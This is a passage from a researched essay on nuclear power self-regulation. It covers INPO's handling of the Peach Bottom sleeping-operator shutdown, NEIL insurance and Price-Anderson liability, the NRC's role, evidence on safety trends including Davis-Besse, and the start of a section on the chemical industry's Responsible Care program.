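On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received information that operators at a Philadelphia Electric Company plant had been sleeping in the control room, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). On March 31, the NRC ordered the plant's running reactor to shut down and both reactors to stay shut. It had concluded that all levels of plant management knew or should have known about the sleeping. Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director, confirms in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against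 Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that the order came after NRC investigators had validated the information.

Pate's letter asking the company to show INPO's findings to the NRC is dated January 11, 1988, more than nine months after the shutdown, and his own detailed chronology records no earlier report by INPO to the NRC. These documents rule out the claim in some later accounts that INPO brought about the shutdown by disclosing its findings.

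That does not quite prove that INPO told the NRC nothing. In September 1987 a reporter for the newsletter *Inside N.R.C.* asked whether INPO had shared any information about the plant. INPO's spokeswoman declined to answer, but said INPO dealt with troubled plants directly and thought that was the best approach. However, the NRC said it issued the order because of new information about sleeping operators, which INPO does not seem to have had. In his letter Pate complained that the company had not told INPO how bad things were.

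INPO became much more forceful after the shutdown. In April 1987, at Everett's request, Pate set up a panel of one of his own assistants and executives from four other utilities to learn the facts and review the company's recovery plan. The company sent the plan to the NRC in August before giving the panel a proper chance to review it.

A committee of the company's directors then asked Pate for a briefing, which he gave on August 28. He told them he had watched crews at every commercial plant of this type in the country, and that operators everywhere had much the same abilities and pride in their work. If those at Peach Bottom behaved differently, he said, the cause had to be the climate managers had set. He thought the company's plan might well satisfy the NRC but would not last, because headquarters had not changed.

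The executives resisted this. The chief operating officer told Pate on September 10 that an outside consulting firm had found that the problems were specific to the plant. The next day the head of that firm told Pate that the problems originated at headquarters, and that he had made this clear to the company weeks before. On September 14 the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, publicly told the executives that their corporate management problems were just as serious as the operators' conduct. The chief operating officer later told a panel member that the hearing was about what he had expected, one hurdle among several.

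In October the NRC put off its review of the company's plan, partly because the plan did not deal with the company's failure to find its own problems. The company reorganized its nuclear management. INPO, which had sent another team in September, returned Peach Bottom's rating to 5. When the company's senior nuclear managers met on October 29 to hear INPO's findings about headquarters, Everett asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganized.

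Pate soon heard that the operators' misconduct had been worse than the company admitted, and in December the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation. He telephoned the chief operating officer and, after a long argument, got access. INPO's reviewer found about seven inches of interview records and no written analysis of them. One or more witnesses reported that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, that operators played video games on the plant's computers and had rubber-band fights, and that the control room sometimes lacked the staff the plant's license required.

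Pate addressed his letter of January 11 to Robert Harrison, the director who led the board's committee, and sent copies to every director. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he blamed the executives most. The company had removed operators, shift supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, but nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced any consequences, so operators there and at other plants would conclude that the company had made scapegoats of its staff. He argued that moving the same managers into new positions would not work, and that the company should hold people accountable while bringing in enough talent from outside.

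He also asked for the letter to go to NEIL, the plant's co-owners, and the NRC's chairman, executive director and regional administrator. INPO did not break its confidentiality rule, since it asked the utility to do the disclosing, but this was still a sharp change. Two months earlier, when Pate sent Everett a report on the company's headquarters, he had asked for advance notice if the company decided to show it to the NRC.

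Austin sent the letter to the NRC on January 29 with a covering note, in which he wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues" but that the company's senior executives accepted full responsibility. He resigned as president on February 3, and Everett retired on April 13, according to Three Mile Island Alert. The group's chronology has mistakes (it places Zech's remarks a year late), but these dates fit the official record. The company chose Joseph Paquette as president on March 7, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). By April 21 he was chief executive and was telling NRC officials that the shutdown order had been necessary, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988).

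That August the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million and 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The company's penalty was the largest ever for a utility, according to NRC (1988). The first reactor restarted in April 1989, and a company spokesman put the total cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

The letter had one effect that Pate may not have intended. The NRC turned down requests for formal public hearings on the origins of the company's problems, partly because INPO's report had already covered them.

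### Why the early warnings failed

INPO gave specific and correct warnings about Peach Bottom's management more than two years before the shutdown. But it addressed them to Everett and his senior managers, the people it was criticizing, who had reason to dispute them. Pate's chronology records no contact between INPO and the directors until August 1987, when the directors asked for it. The chief executives on INPO's board received copies of its evaluation reports, but the chronology mentions no attempt by any of them to press Everett before the shutdown. The small model in the previous section predicts this reluctance.

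INPO also missed the worst of the misconduct. Its teams came for only two weeks at a time, and the telephone call about the locker room suggests that people behave differently when they know inspectors are watching. The General Electric engineers, by contrast, worked the operators' shifts for months.

Pate argued in his letter that putting outsiders on the shifts undermined the managers who ought to be in charge. He thought the engineers had probably made the operators behave worse, and he urged the company to cut back the extra layers of checking it was adding to please the NRC. He may have been right about morale, but the engineers gave the NRC evidence that INPO's evaluations had not produced.

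The NRC's milder measures had about as little effect on Philadelphia Electric as INPO's grades did. The NRC tried an enforcement conference, a $200,000 penalty, a severe assessment, a letter and a private meeting with its chairman. The company changed after the NRC stopped the plant from operating, which INPO has no power to do. By October 1987 replacement electricity was costing the company an extra $5 million a month, and it could not restart the plant without the NRC's consent.

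Peer pressure probably had some effect after that. For nine months following the shutdown, the company had disciplined people at the plant and reorganized headquarters, but its two top executives kept their jobs. Then Pate blamed headquarters in a letter to every director and asked for copies to go to the regulator, the insurer and the co-owners. The president was gone within a month. Three Mile Island Alert credits the letter with both executives' departures. The timing supports this for Austin, but the letter was not the only cause. Zech had already criticized the corporate managers in public, NRC staff had put off reviewing the company's plan, and the governor of Pennsylvania had asked for hearings on its management. The directors could no longer ignore the crisis, and in INPO's letter Pate told them what to do about it.

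Peach Bottom is also unusual because outsiders can read INPO's side of it, which became public only because the pressure failed and a crisis followed. Pate did not name the other three plants that had received the lowest grade by January 1986. If their owners gave in after a private letter or an uncomfortable meeting with other chief executives, peer pressure would have worked, but INPO's confidentiality would keep outsiders from knowing.

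## The insurer and the regulator behind the nuclear industry's inspections

INPO could embarrass a chief executive, but it could not fine his company or close his plant. Utilities took its criticism seriously partly because an insurer read its reports and the NRC could stop a reactor. State price-setting also helped, because it let utilities charge their customers for much of the cost of safety.

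### What a bad grade costs at NEIL

The utilities founded NEIL in 1980 in response to Three Mile Island, according to Wikipedia's *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. It is a mutual, owned by its customers, and it pays to repair and decontaminate a damaged plant. Separate liability insurance covers harm to neighbors. Captive International (2019) quotes a rating agency as saying that NEIL "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage in the US". An owner in a dispute with NEIL therefore has almost no other source of property insurance.

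One of NEIL's policies is in the NRC's public files, because the NRC requires reactor owners to carry property insurance and report on it. Clark (2015) submitted the policy for the two-reactor South Texas plant in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*. For the year from April 2014, the plant paid a premium of $4,785,000 for cover of up to $1.5 billion per accident, and would bear the first $2.5 million of most losses itself.

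If INPO gives a plant a 5, its lowest grade, the owner must tell NEIL within seven days and pay an extra premium. Telling NEIL is a condition of the cover, so NEIL may refuse to pay after an accident if the owner hid a 5. The policy also ends automatically if INPO suspends the owner's membership and nobody tells NEIL within five business days.

That is looser than a rule that every customer must belong to INPO, because an owner that reports its suspension promptly keeps its cover for the moment. But NEIL's board can cancel any policy on 60 days' notice, and it would probably cancel that owner's. In 1980 utility executives could describe the link between insurance and INPO membership only as an agreement in principle, but it later became part of the contract.

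NEIL searches INPO's evaluation reports for anything that could affect whether a plant is insurable, so it can learn about a weak plant before the plant gets a 5 from INPO.

Wallace lists premiums and coverage among the things an INPO rating affects, but he gives no amounts. The South Texas premium suggests that the surcharge is a modest threat, though losing coverage altogether is a much larger one. If a 5 had doubled the premium, the plant would have paid another $4.8 million a year. Replacement electricity cost Philadelphia Electric about that much every month while Peach Bottom was closed, and those were 1987 dollars. The clause also applies only to a 5, which INPO rarely gives, so it doesn't reward an owner for improving a plant from a 4 to a 2.

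Insurance also creates moral hazard. In the model, the $30 million precaution saves an uninsured company $12 million in expected losses. If an insurer pays $900 million of the $1 billion that an accident costs the company, the saving falls to $3 million, and the expected penalty needed to make the company act rises from $18 million to $27 million. An insurer that does not monitor its customers therefore makes the free-rider problem worse.

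NEIL can inspect a plant at any reasonable time, and it makes some of its safety standards mandatory. When an owner breaks one of these, NEIL can raise the premium and the deductible, normally from the 31st day after written notice. If it finds a dangerous condition, it can ask the owner to take the equipment out of service, and can suspend cover immediately if the owner refuses. It can also suspend cover when the NRC orders a reactor to shut down.

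Members have a reason to accept this, because they would pay for one another's accidents. If claims exceed its funds, NEIL can demand up to ten times the annual premium from each member. For South Texas, that maximum was $47.85 million, payable within 20 business days. A utility that leaves remains liable for each policy year until six years after that year ends. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* says that NEIL has never used this right. To make sure members could pay, NEIL requires them to keep an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral.

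An owner that objects to a NEIL decision can ask for a panel of employees from other member companies, usually five of them, to hear both sides. The panel's opinion is not binding, and an owner that still disagrees can go to arbitration.

### Paying for an accident at another company's reactor

Congress set up a similar arrangement for harm to the public in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), Congress wanted to make money available for victims and to remove the fear of enormous claims that discouraged companies from entering the nuclear business. The act capped the industry's liability for a single accident, and the government agreed to cover part of the sum.

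By 1975 private insurers were offering only $125 million of cover against a liability cap of $560 million, and Congress wanted to phase out the government's share. *The Price-Anderson Act* (2005), an analysis of the law, explains that Congress's solution was a retrospective premium, which falls due only after an accident. Every plant would owe up to $5 million after an accident at any plant. At that rate, 87 plants could have covered the $435 million gap without government help.

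These payments form a second layer of cover above the private insurance. The NRC adjusts the maximum for inflation, and in October 2023 set it at about $158 million per reactor for each accident, with no more than about $25 million due in any one year. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers, also inspects plants and adds a surcharge where it finds weaknesses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that these surcharges correlate with INPO's private safety index. Inspectors from the pool and INPO may notice the same weak plants, so the correlation does not show that the pool relies on INPO. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and favors a larger role for insurers.

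Devanney, who writes a blog critical of nuclear regulation, argues that the industry created INPO because of the second layer. In his account, the owners realized only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another, which he calls a "suicide pact", and reacted immediately. He gives no evidence of what the owners were thinking.

The dates count against the simplest version of this claim, because the liability dates from 1975 and no inspection body appeared until 1979. In between, a reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio had essentially the same failure that later occurred at Three Mile Island. A shift supervisor worked out what was happening and prevented any damage, but by Devanney's own account nobody passed the lesson on to the rest of the industry. Owners had a good reason to pass it on if they knew they would have to pay for one another's accidents.

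Devanney can reply that the owners had not yet noticed this liability, so a better test is whether it was large enough to matter once they did. In 1979 an owner of two reactors owed at most $10 million after an accident at another company's plant. INPO's dues for the same owner, with both reactors on one site, were about $117,000 a year. If this liability had been the only reason to join, the dues would have been worth paying only if INPO lowered the yearly chance of a major accident somewhere in the country by about 1.2 percentage points.

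Whether INPO could do that depended on how likely accidents were, and Trout cites two estimates. The government's Rasmussen Report had estimated one serious accident per 20,000 years of running a reactor. In 1981, Chernick and colleagues calculated from insurers' premiums that the insurers were assuming about one per 400. The table applies both estimates to the roughly 70 reactors then running.

| Estimate | Chance of a serious accident somewhere in a year | Share of accidents INPO had to prevent to be worth its dues |
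|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Report | 0.35% | Impossible, even if it prevented all of them |
| Insurers' premiums | 17.5% | About one in fifteen |

According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer to the truth. But the second row overstates the case for Devanney's theory, because owners pay into the second layer only when the public's claims exceed the private insurance. Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, and the claims still didn't exceed the private insurance.

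So the second layer was probably a minor motive in 1979, when utilities also faced cancelled plants, tighter rules and delays at the NRC. The liability is much larger now, but all of the increase came after INPO was founded. The larger liability may help explain why utilities have stayed in INPO.

### The NRC's agreement with INPO

Rees described the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has little need to mention the agency, because a chief executive who dismisses INPO's criticism knows that the NRC could suspend his license or shut his reactor, as it did at Peach Bottom.

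The NRC and INPO work under a memorandum of agreement, with more detailed plans for areas where both are active. As INPO described its role in 2007, it must not become an extension of the NRC or an advocate for the utilities, and it stays out of campaigns to promote nuclear power. The NRC can observe some of INPO's field work if the plant's owner agrees, and sit in on meetings of the board that accredits training. It also uses operating data that INPO collects.

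The NRC relies on INPO most heavily for training. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told the agency to act on training. According to the National Academies' *The Regulatory Environment*, written by an expert panel in the late 1980s, the NRC let INPO take the lead in writing the criteria and accrediting each utility's programs, and limited its own role to reviewing INPO's accreditation. But the NRC itself set the minimum requirements for the number and qualifications of operators on each shift. The utilities founded their training academy in 1985, when the likely alternative was a set of detailed federal rules.

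The panel saw the same pattern elsewhere. In the early 1980s the NRC had considered stricter rules on how utilities organize and manage their plants. The industry expanded its own programs in those years, and the NRC then started fewer initiatives on training, management and performance measurement. The panel asked whether this was wise, and how the public could take part when companies regulate themselves. It knew of no research on the NRC that could answer these questions.

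### Why the threat has to last

Some critics thought the NRC was too weak to frighten anyone. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, found that since 1984 the agency had closed 33 of 62 high-priority general safety problems without requiring plants to do anything. It also quotes an NRC commissioner who complained in 1985 that the agency was "so eager to stymie its own ability to carry out its responsibilities". Devanney tells of a manager at a university research reactor who put a harmless error in his paperwork before each NRC inspection so that the inspector would have something to find. The manager said he worried far more about his insurer's inspectors.

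The count of 33 does not show how many problems the NRC was wrong to close, since further study can show that a problem is smaller than it first seemed. An agency can also be lenient about general problems and still shut down a plant when it loses patience with the owner. Even a small risk of a shutdown could matter to a utility. Peach Bottom's shutdown cost its owner about $300 million, so avoiding a 5% chance of a similar one would be worth about $15 million.

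The threat also has to be believable. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*, contrast nuclear power with banking. Other power stations can replace a reactor's electricity, so a government can afford to close the whole industry, and several European countries decided to give up nuclear power after the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan. Because people regard the financial sector as essential to the economy, a reckless bank puts its rivals in less danger of losing their business. (Taylor and Wolak credit the remark about hostages to Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, and not to Lee. It may have been a common saying among utility executives.)

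Taylor and Wolak also point out that the NRC must base a licensing decision on evidence given at a public hearing, where opponents can cross-examine the owner's witnesses. The process is slow and favors companies that can afford good lawyers. But an owner that privately rejects INPO's criticism still risks having to answer similar criticism at a public hearing.

Neil Gunningham and Rees argue that self-regulation keeps working only if the threat of government intervention persists, and Trout draws on them to argue that public and private regulation can support each other. A single scare may be enough to make companies join a program. But precautions cost money every year, and companies need more outside pressure to keep paying for them as people forget the accident.

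Nuclear power offers no clean test of this argument, because INPO has never operated without the NRC. Devanney believes plants would be just as safe if the NRC disappeared tomorrow. A reader who had been through both kinds of inspection replied that his plant would "bend over backwards" to please INPO but would fight the NRC when it thought that was justified. This suggests INPO had some authority of its own, but the reader worked at a plant that the NRC could have closed.

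The NRC's priorities are also changing. In 2024 Congress required it to revise its mission statement to reflect the benefits of nuclear energy to society (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026). The agency can still close an unsafe plant, but utilities may come to expect it to do so less readily.

### Regional monopolies and regulated prices

When INPO began, a utility was normally the only seller of electricity in its region. Its customers could not leave if safety spending raised their bills, and it could not win customers from a utility whose reactor was out of service. A utility that lent an engineer to a weak plant in another state paid some salary but lost no sales. But a chemical company that taught a rival to run its plant better might be helping it compete for the same customers.

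State agencies set a utility's prices to cover its approved costs, plus a return on the money it had invested in its plants. Devanney points out that when the NRC's rules made a plant more expensive to build, the owner's investment rose, and so did its profits. A utility could therefore recover much of its safety spending, or even profit from it, as long as the state agency approved.

The invented figures used earlier for a precaution that costs $30 million show how much this matters.

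| What customers pay for | Cost of the precaution to the company | Company's own expected gain | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 million | $12 million | No |
| 60% of the precaution | $12 million | $12 million | Yes, just |
| 60% of the precaution and 60% of the company's own $1 billion accident loss | $12 million | $6 million | No |

If customers pay for 60% of the precaution, the company buys it even without a penalty. If customers must also pay for 60% of the damage after an accident, the company has half as much reason to prevent one and no longer buys the precaution. Regulated prices therefore help safety only when the state agency lets the company pass on a larger share of prevention costs than of accident costs.

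Taylor and Wolak note that regulators also control a plant's revenue, so reckless operation brings in little extra profit. Some owners could probably still keep the savings from skipped maintenance until the state next reviewed their prices.

By the late 1980s several states were experimenting with prices that rewarded low-cost operation, usually by letting a utility keep part of any savings and making it bear part of any overrun. The National Academies panel worried that utilities would respond by cutting maintenance. It also cited evidence, though not statistically significant, that well-managed plants had fewer safety-related events and lower long-run costs, which would make such cuts a mistake even for the owner.

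Changes in the electricity industry since about 1990 have weakened these conditions, and Taylor and Wolak think safety regulation may have to change as a result. INPO reported in 2007 that its members still shared operating information, although they now competed in some areas. They kept cost and marketing data to themselves, and INPO expected them not to use what they learned from one another for commercial advantage.

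## Whether the inspections made nuclear plants safer

American nuclear plants ran far more smoothly in the 2010s than when the utilities founded INPO. INPO's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine, because every plant owner belonged to it and many other things changed in the same years.

### What improved after 1980

Engineers commonly use four measures. The first is unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which protective equipment stops a reactor because something has gone wrong. The second is safety-system failures, in which backup equipment, such as an emergency cooling pump, does not work in a test or an emergency. The other two are the radiation dose workers receive and the capacity factor, which is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year.

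In his 2015 talk, Ellis summed up the industry's record with the unlabeled figures "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th". The first pair is almost certainly the capability factor, because another of his slides shows it at about 92%. This measure is similar to the capacity factor but excludes losses beyond the plant managers' control. The second pair fits automatic shutdowns per reactor per year, and "1/6th" is probably the workers' radiation dose compared with its earlier level. He gave no figure that fits safety-system failures.

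| Measure (probable reading) | Around INPO's founding | Around 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability factor of a typical plant | 63% | 92% |
| Automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor in a year | 7 | 0 |
| Workers' radiation dose | Starting level | One-sixth of the starting level |

Fewer automatic shutdowns are good for safety, since each one stresses equipment and something else may fail during it. The capacity factor is a weaker measure of safety, because an owner can raise it for a while by putting off inspections.

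Output was also rising before INPO existed. *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a trade article from Reliabilityweb, gives an average capacity factor of 48% in 1971. *A Dynamic Programming Model of U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Rothwell and Rust, 1995) gives 71% for 1992. The average was about 90% in the decade to 2010, and Ellis's median stayed between 90.9% and 92.0% from 2007 to 2014. These sources mix averages with medians, so only the broad pattern is reliable. The capacity factor rose about 15 points in the 1970s, about 8 in INPO's first dozen years, and about 20 after that. The slower rise in INPO's first dozen years is weak evidence against INPO, because utilities were also making the changes that the NRC required after Three Mile Island, and some of that work probably kept reactors out of service.

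None of these measures captures the risk of a disaster directly. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the losses from nuclear incidents in five successive periods between 1957 and 2011. Incidents became less frequent after the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents, but the pattern of severity among the worst ones did not change significantly, so an incident was about as likely as before to become very costly. Fewer incidents should still mean fewer disasters. Each period contained only 25 incidents, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in severity.

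### Why INPO's share is unknown

The owners of every American nuclear plant joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members' plants with non-members' plants. They can only compare the same plants before and after 1979, and those comparisons also include the effects of everything else that changed.

The NRC's own investigation of Three Mile Island concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were management problems and that the agency had virtually ignored operator training, according to *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry* (Alexander, 2004). The NRC then set up a program and a new division to deal with operator licensing, procedures, staffing and management. INPO was working on the same subjects, so either body could have caused a fall in operators' mistakes.

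Utilities also lengthened the planned time between refuelings from 12 months to 18, which raises the capacity factor without making plants safer. If refueling takes two months, a plant is available 86% of the time when it runs for 12 months between refuelings and 90% when it runs for 18. The longer interval may even add a little risk, since Rothwell and Rust treat maintenance during refueling as partly renewing the plant and making a forced shutdown less likely.

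The mix of plants changed too. The number in operation rose by about two-thirds in the decade after the accident, and new plants tend to have early faults that their owners then fix. Later, some weak plants closed. Lochbaum (2017) describes one, the Zion plant in Illinois, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group. By July 1997 the NRC had received 27 allegations from Zion's workers that year, more than half of them about retaliation for raising safety concerns. In January 1998 the owner announced that it would close both reactors, leaving many known problems unfixed.

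Closures like this improve the industry's average even if no surviving plant gets better. Suppose 100 reactors average two automatic shutdowns a year, and the worst ten average eight. If those ten close, the industry's average falls by a third, to 1.3.

The same difficulty affects research on the regulator. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of nuclear licensing, examined whether public pressure and tighter scrutiny had made plants safer once they were running, but states that its data and methods cannot credibly establish cause.

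INPO may still deserve much of the credit. If it spread each plant's lessons to all the others, plants across the country would have improved together, as they did. But a national regulator, growing experience and better equipment would have produced much the same pattern.

### Interviews, a simulation and a survey

Rees's interviews and documents are good evidence that INPO's pressure sometimes changed what utilities did. They are weaker evidence that accidents became less likely, since interviewees who had spent years building or working with INPO had reason to think it worked. Rees also finished his research well before the worst discovery at an INPO member's plant, in 2002.

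Khan (1998), part of a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to simulate what a utility learns through INPO and how that changes its performance. *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* links a model of how information moves between INPO and the utilities to an existing model of one nuclear utility. Both models use system dynamics, a method that represents an organization as quantities that change over time and affect one another. For example, a utility with more repairs waiting has more breakdowns, which take staff away from repairs.

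A model like this can show how INPO's reports might reduce shutdowns and raise output, and how long that might take. It cannot measure the real effect unless researchers can separately estimate how much a plant learns from a report, because simulated plants will improve a lot if the modeler assumes that they learn a lot. Researchers who tried to estimate that learning from actual shutdowns would face the attribution problem again.

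*Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), by an expert committee of the National Research Council, describes the results of an INPO survey on safety culture, meaning how far people at a plant put safety ahead of other goals. INPO questioned workers at 63 plants, 97% of those operating. About 46 people replied at each plant, or 48% of those asked. Morrow and Barnes found in 2012 that plants with better answers also had fewer unplanned shutdowns, fewer hours of forced outage and fewer problems in inspections.

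So INPO's questions seem to measure something real about a plant. But Morrow and Barnes compared the answers with performance over the same period, so the link may partly reflect bad years making workers gloomier about their managers. They said more research was needed to know whether the relationships last. The survey also does not show whether a plant's culture improves after INPO criticizes it.

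### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, which holds the nuclear fuel and the hot, pressurized cooling water. The cavity was about five inches long, four to five inches wide and six inches deep. Only the stainless steel lining, between a quarter and three-eighths of an inch thick, held the water in. Lochbaum writes that if the lining had broken, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island. The GAO, Congress's auditor, called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial nuclear plant since 1979.

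The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction. The NRC explains that heat and pressure can crack some of the metal parts. Water then seeps out and evaporates, and the boric acid it leaves behind can corrode the lid.

The corrosion took years. NRC inspectors found that it had left evidence by 1998 at the latest and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several opportunities to find it, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. One speaker at a public meeting said the lid had probably been poorly maintained from about 1996, according to a transcript published by the Department of Energy. Lochbaum blames the managers for repeatedly getting in the way of cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor quickly.

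The corrosion at Davis-Besse is a test of how well INPO did one of its main jobs, passing on lessons from other plants. Two similar cases had occurred in 1987. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of an NRC task force's investigation, lists among the causes the failure of the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry to follow up relevant operating experience. It does not name INPO there, but utilities had given INPO the job of spreading such experience and checking that plants acted on it.

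FirstEnergy admitted that its staff had not correctly applied what the industry knew about boric acid. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they expected cracks to appear at other plants first because theirs was fairly new. The NRC replied that the staff had thought such cracking "can't happen". So the plant's staff knew about the warnings, much as Peach Bottom's staff had known about the control-rod mistakes at other plants.

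What INPO told FirstEnergy before 2002 is not public, but an INPO team probably visited the plant at least once between 1998 and 2002. Either the team missed the problem with the lid, or INPO warned FirstEnergy but failed to get it to fix the problem. It seems more likely that the team missed the cavity itself, because inspectors spend much of their time watching crews at work, and the lid is hard to examine while the reactor is running. But it should have been easier to notice that managers were cutting short cleaning and repairs to save time, and INPO's evaluations cover maintenance and management.

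The NRC did no better. By Lochbaum's account, it thought Davis-Besse was the safest plant in its region, if not the country, and shifted inspectors' time to other plants. It had strong signs that the plant was breaking the agency's rules, but its inspector general found that it let the reactor run until February 16, 2002, because staff wanted something close to absolute proof of danger before ordering a shutdown.

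INPO responded with a confidential report to the utilities, and someone leaked it to *The New York Times* in November 2002. According to the radio report *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002), its main warning was that the plant had put production ahead of safety and that this might be a wider problem in the industry. In 2004 INPO published principles for a healthy safety culture, including that decisions should put safety first. The timing suggests that Davis-Besse was a large part of the reason. INPO's survey of workers came later.

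The NRC fined the company a record $5.45 million. It also trained its resident inspectors to look at safety culture and wrote procedures for assessing it at weak plants. It let Davis-Besse restart in March 2004, on condition that an independent firm assess the plant's safety culture every year for at least five years.

The corroded lid at Davis-Besse was one case in more than two decades, so it does not prove that INPO's inspections are useless. The country had 69 reactors of this general type, and checks at the others produced much better results. But the routine measures rose through the 1990s while the lid was corroding, and postponing the cleaning would have improved the plant's output figures. When the NRC judged Davis-Besse one of the best plants in the country, it was relying on signs that did not reveal the danger.

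### Plants that utilities sold to competitive owners

Davis-Besse's managers were trying to save money and time, so it matters whether competition makes owners more likely to do this. Utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent power producers, mostly after 2000. These buyers had no regulated prices to cover their costs, so they sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit or bore the loss. Some policymakers feared they would neglect safety, while others expected them to run the reactors better.

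*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing the change at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at reactors they kept. For example, if yearly shutdowns fell from 1.2 to 0.7 at the sold reactors and from 1.2 to 0.9 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year, because shutdowns fell by 0.3 even without a sale. This removes the effect of nationwide changes, including most of what the NRC and INPO did, as long as both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

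Safety improved on various measures at the sold reactors relative to the others, and the sold reactors also produced more electricity. In a 2014 post on the London School of Economics blog, Hausman suggested that the new owners managed and maintained their plants better because a smoothly running reactor earned them more money. Utilities with regulated prices had less reason to do this, since they could pass on their costs.

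Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai disputed the size of the effect in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. They reanalyzed automatic shutdowns, correcting what they saw as problems in the data and the method, and found a much smaller effect. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. So it is uncertain whether the sales made plants safer. But even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the fear that competition would soon bring a wave of shutdowns looks wrong.

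These results cover only some of the ways competition might harm safety. Hausman points out that the risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with the ordinary measures of safety. At Davis-Besse, the risk did not follow those measures, at least for some years. An owner that wants a steady income has a strong motive to prevent shutdowns next year, but a much weaker one to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen.

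Owners may also behave worse when they are losing money. Trout cites studies of other industries that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with low profit margins.

The new owners were still inspected. They still belonged to INPO, and the NRC could still close their plants. Hausman argues that reactors will always need strict safety rules. Her study is good evidence that owners can compete on price without safety getting visibly worse while INPO and the NRC are watching them, but it does not show what competing owners would do without inspectors.

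### Secrecy and dependence

INPO's critics object to its secrecy and to its dependence on the companies it inspects. Paul Gunter of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a watchdog group, told Schaefer that Davis-Besse had shown that the industry's real mission was to produce more electricity by reducing federal oversight.

The documents that have become public suggest that INPO does not flatter its members. It gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade more than a year before the NRC closed the plant. After Davis-Besse, it privately made much the same criticism that Gunter made publicly, that companies had put production first. Ellis, who used to run INPO, argues that it is independent of its members and its board in practice, partly because its president comes from outside the industry. He also said that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

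A stronger criticism is that INPO's candor often changed nothing until the government acted. Lochbaum describes nine cases of poor safety culture at American plants between the mid-1990s and 2016, all at plants owned by INPO members, and concludes that in every case the owner began to fix the problem only after the NRC intervened.

At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, workers were afraid to report problems, and managers routinely moved fuel out of one reactor sooner than its license allowed. All three reactors shut down in 1996. One never reopened, and the others stayed closed for more than two years. The NRC had known about the early fuel transfers and tolerated them until its inspector general objected. So the regulator was sometimes slow to act, but it had the power to keep a plant shut.

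Lochbaum chose his examples from the NRC's records, so they would not include a plant whose problems INPO had quietly corrected. His nine cases show that INPO's pressure sometimes fails, but not how often.

The National Research Council's committee found a similar weakness in another voluntary program, the guidelines for managing severe accidents that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had let the industry adopt. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, an NRC task force checked the plants, found that they had applied the guidelines inconsistently, and recommended a binding rule. The committee also urged the industry and the NRC to disclose more about how they assess safety culture, as long as this does not discourage people from reporting problems.

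If INPO released its old grades, they could help researchers test whether the inspections made plants safer, which the industry trends leave open. Researchers could compare plants that narrowly got a bad grade with plants that narrowly avoided one, and see whether the first group improved more in the next few years. They would have to compare plants with similar records, because a plant that gets a bad grade in its worst year will probably do better the next year anyway.

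Defenders can reply that even old disclosures would make engineers less open with INPO's teams. This is a serious objection to publishing interview notes or last year's report, but a much weaker one to publishing a single grade from the 1980s, because most of the managers involved retired long ago. INPO's papers on Peach Bottom, which include far more than grades, have been in the NRC's public files for decades, and utilities still let INPO's teams into their plants.

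## What the chemical industry's program required of its members

Unlike INPO, Responsible Care did not require inspections in its first decade, so its effect on a chemical company depended on what the chief executive had signed and how honestly the company assessed itself.

The American program probably dates from 1988, though King and Lenox date it to 1989, as does Nash. According to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, its board approved Responsible Care in September 1988 and its members changed the bylaws on October 30. Debra Phillips, who later directed the program, also dates its adoption to the end of October and describes it as an obligation of membership from the start.

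### Activities instead of results

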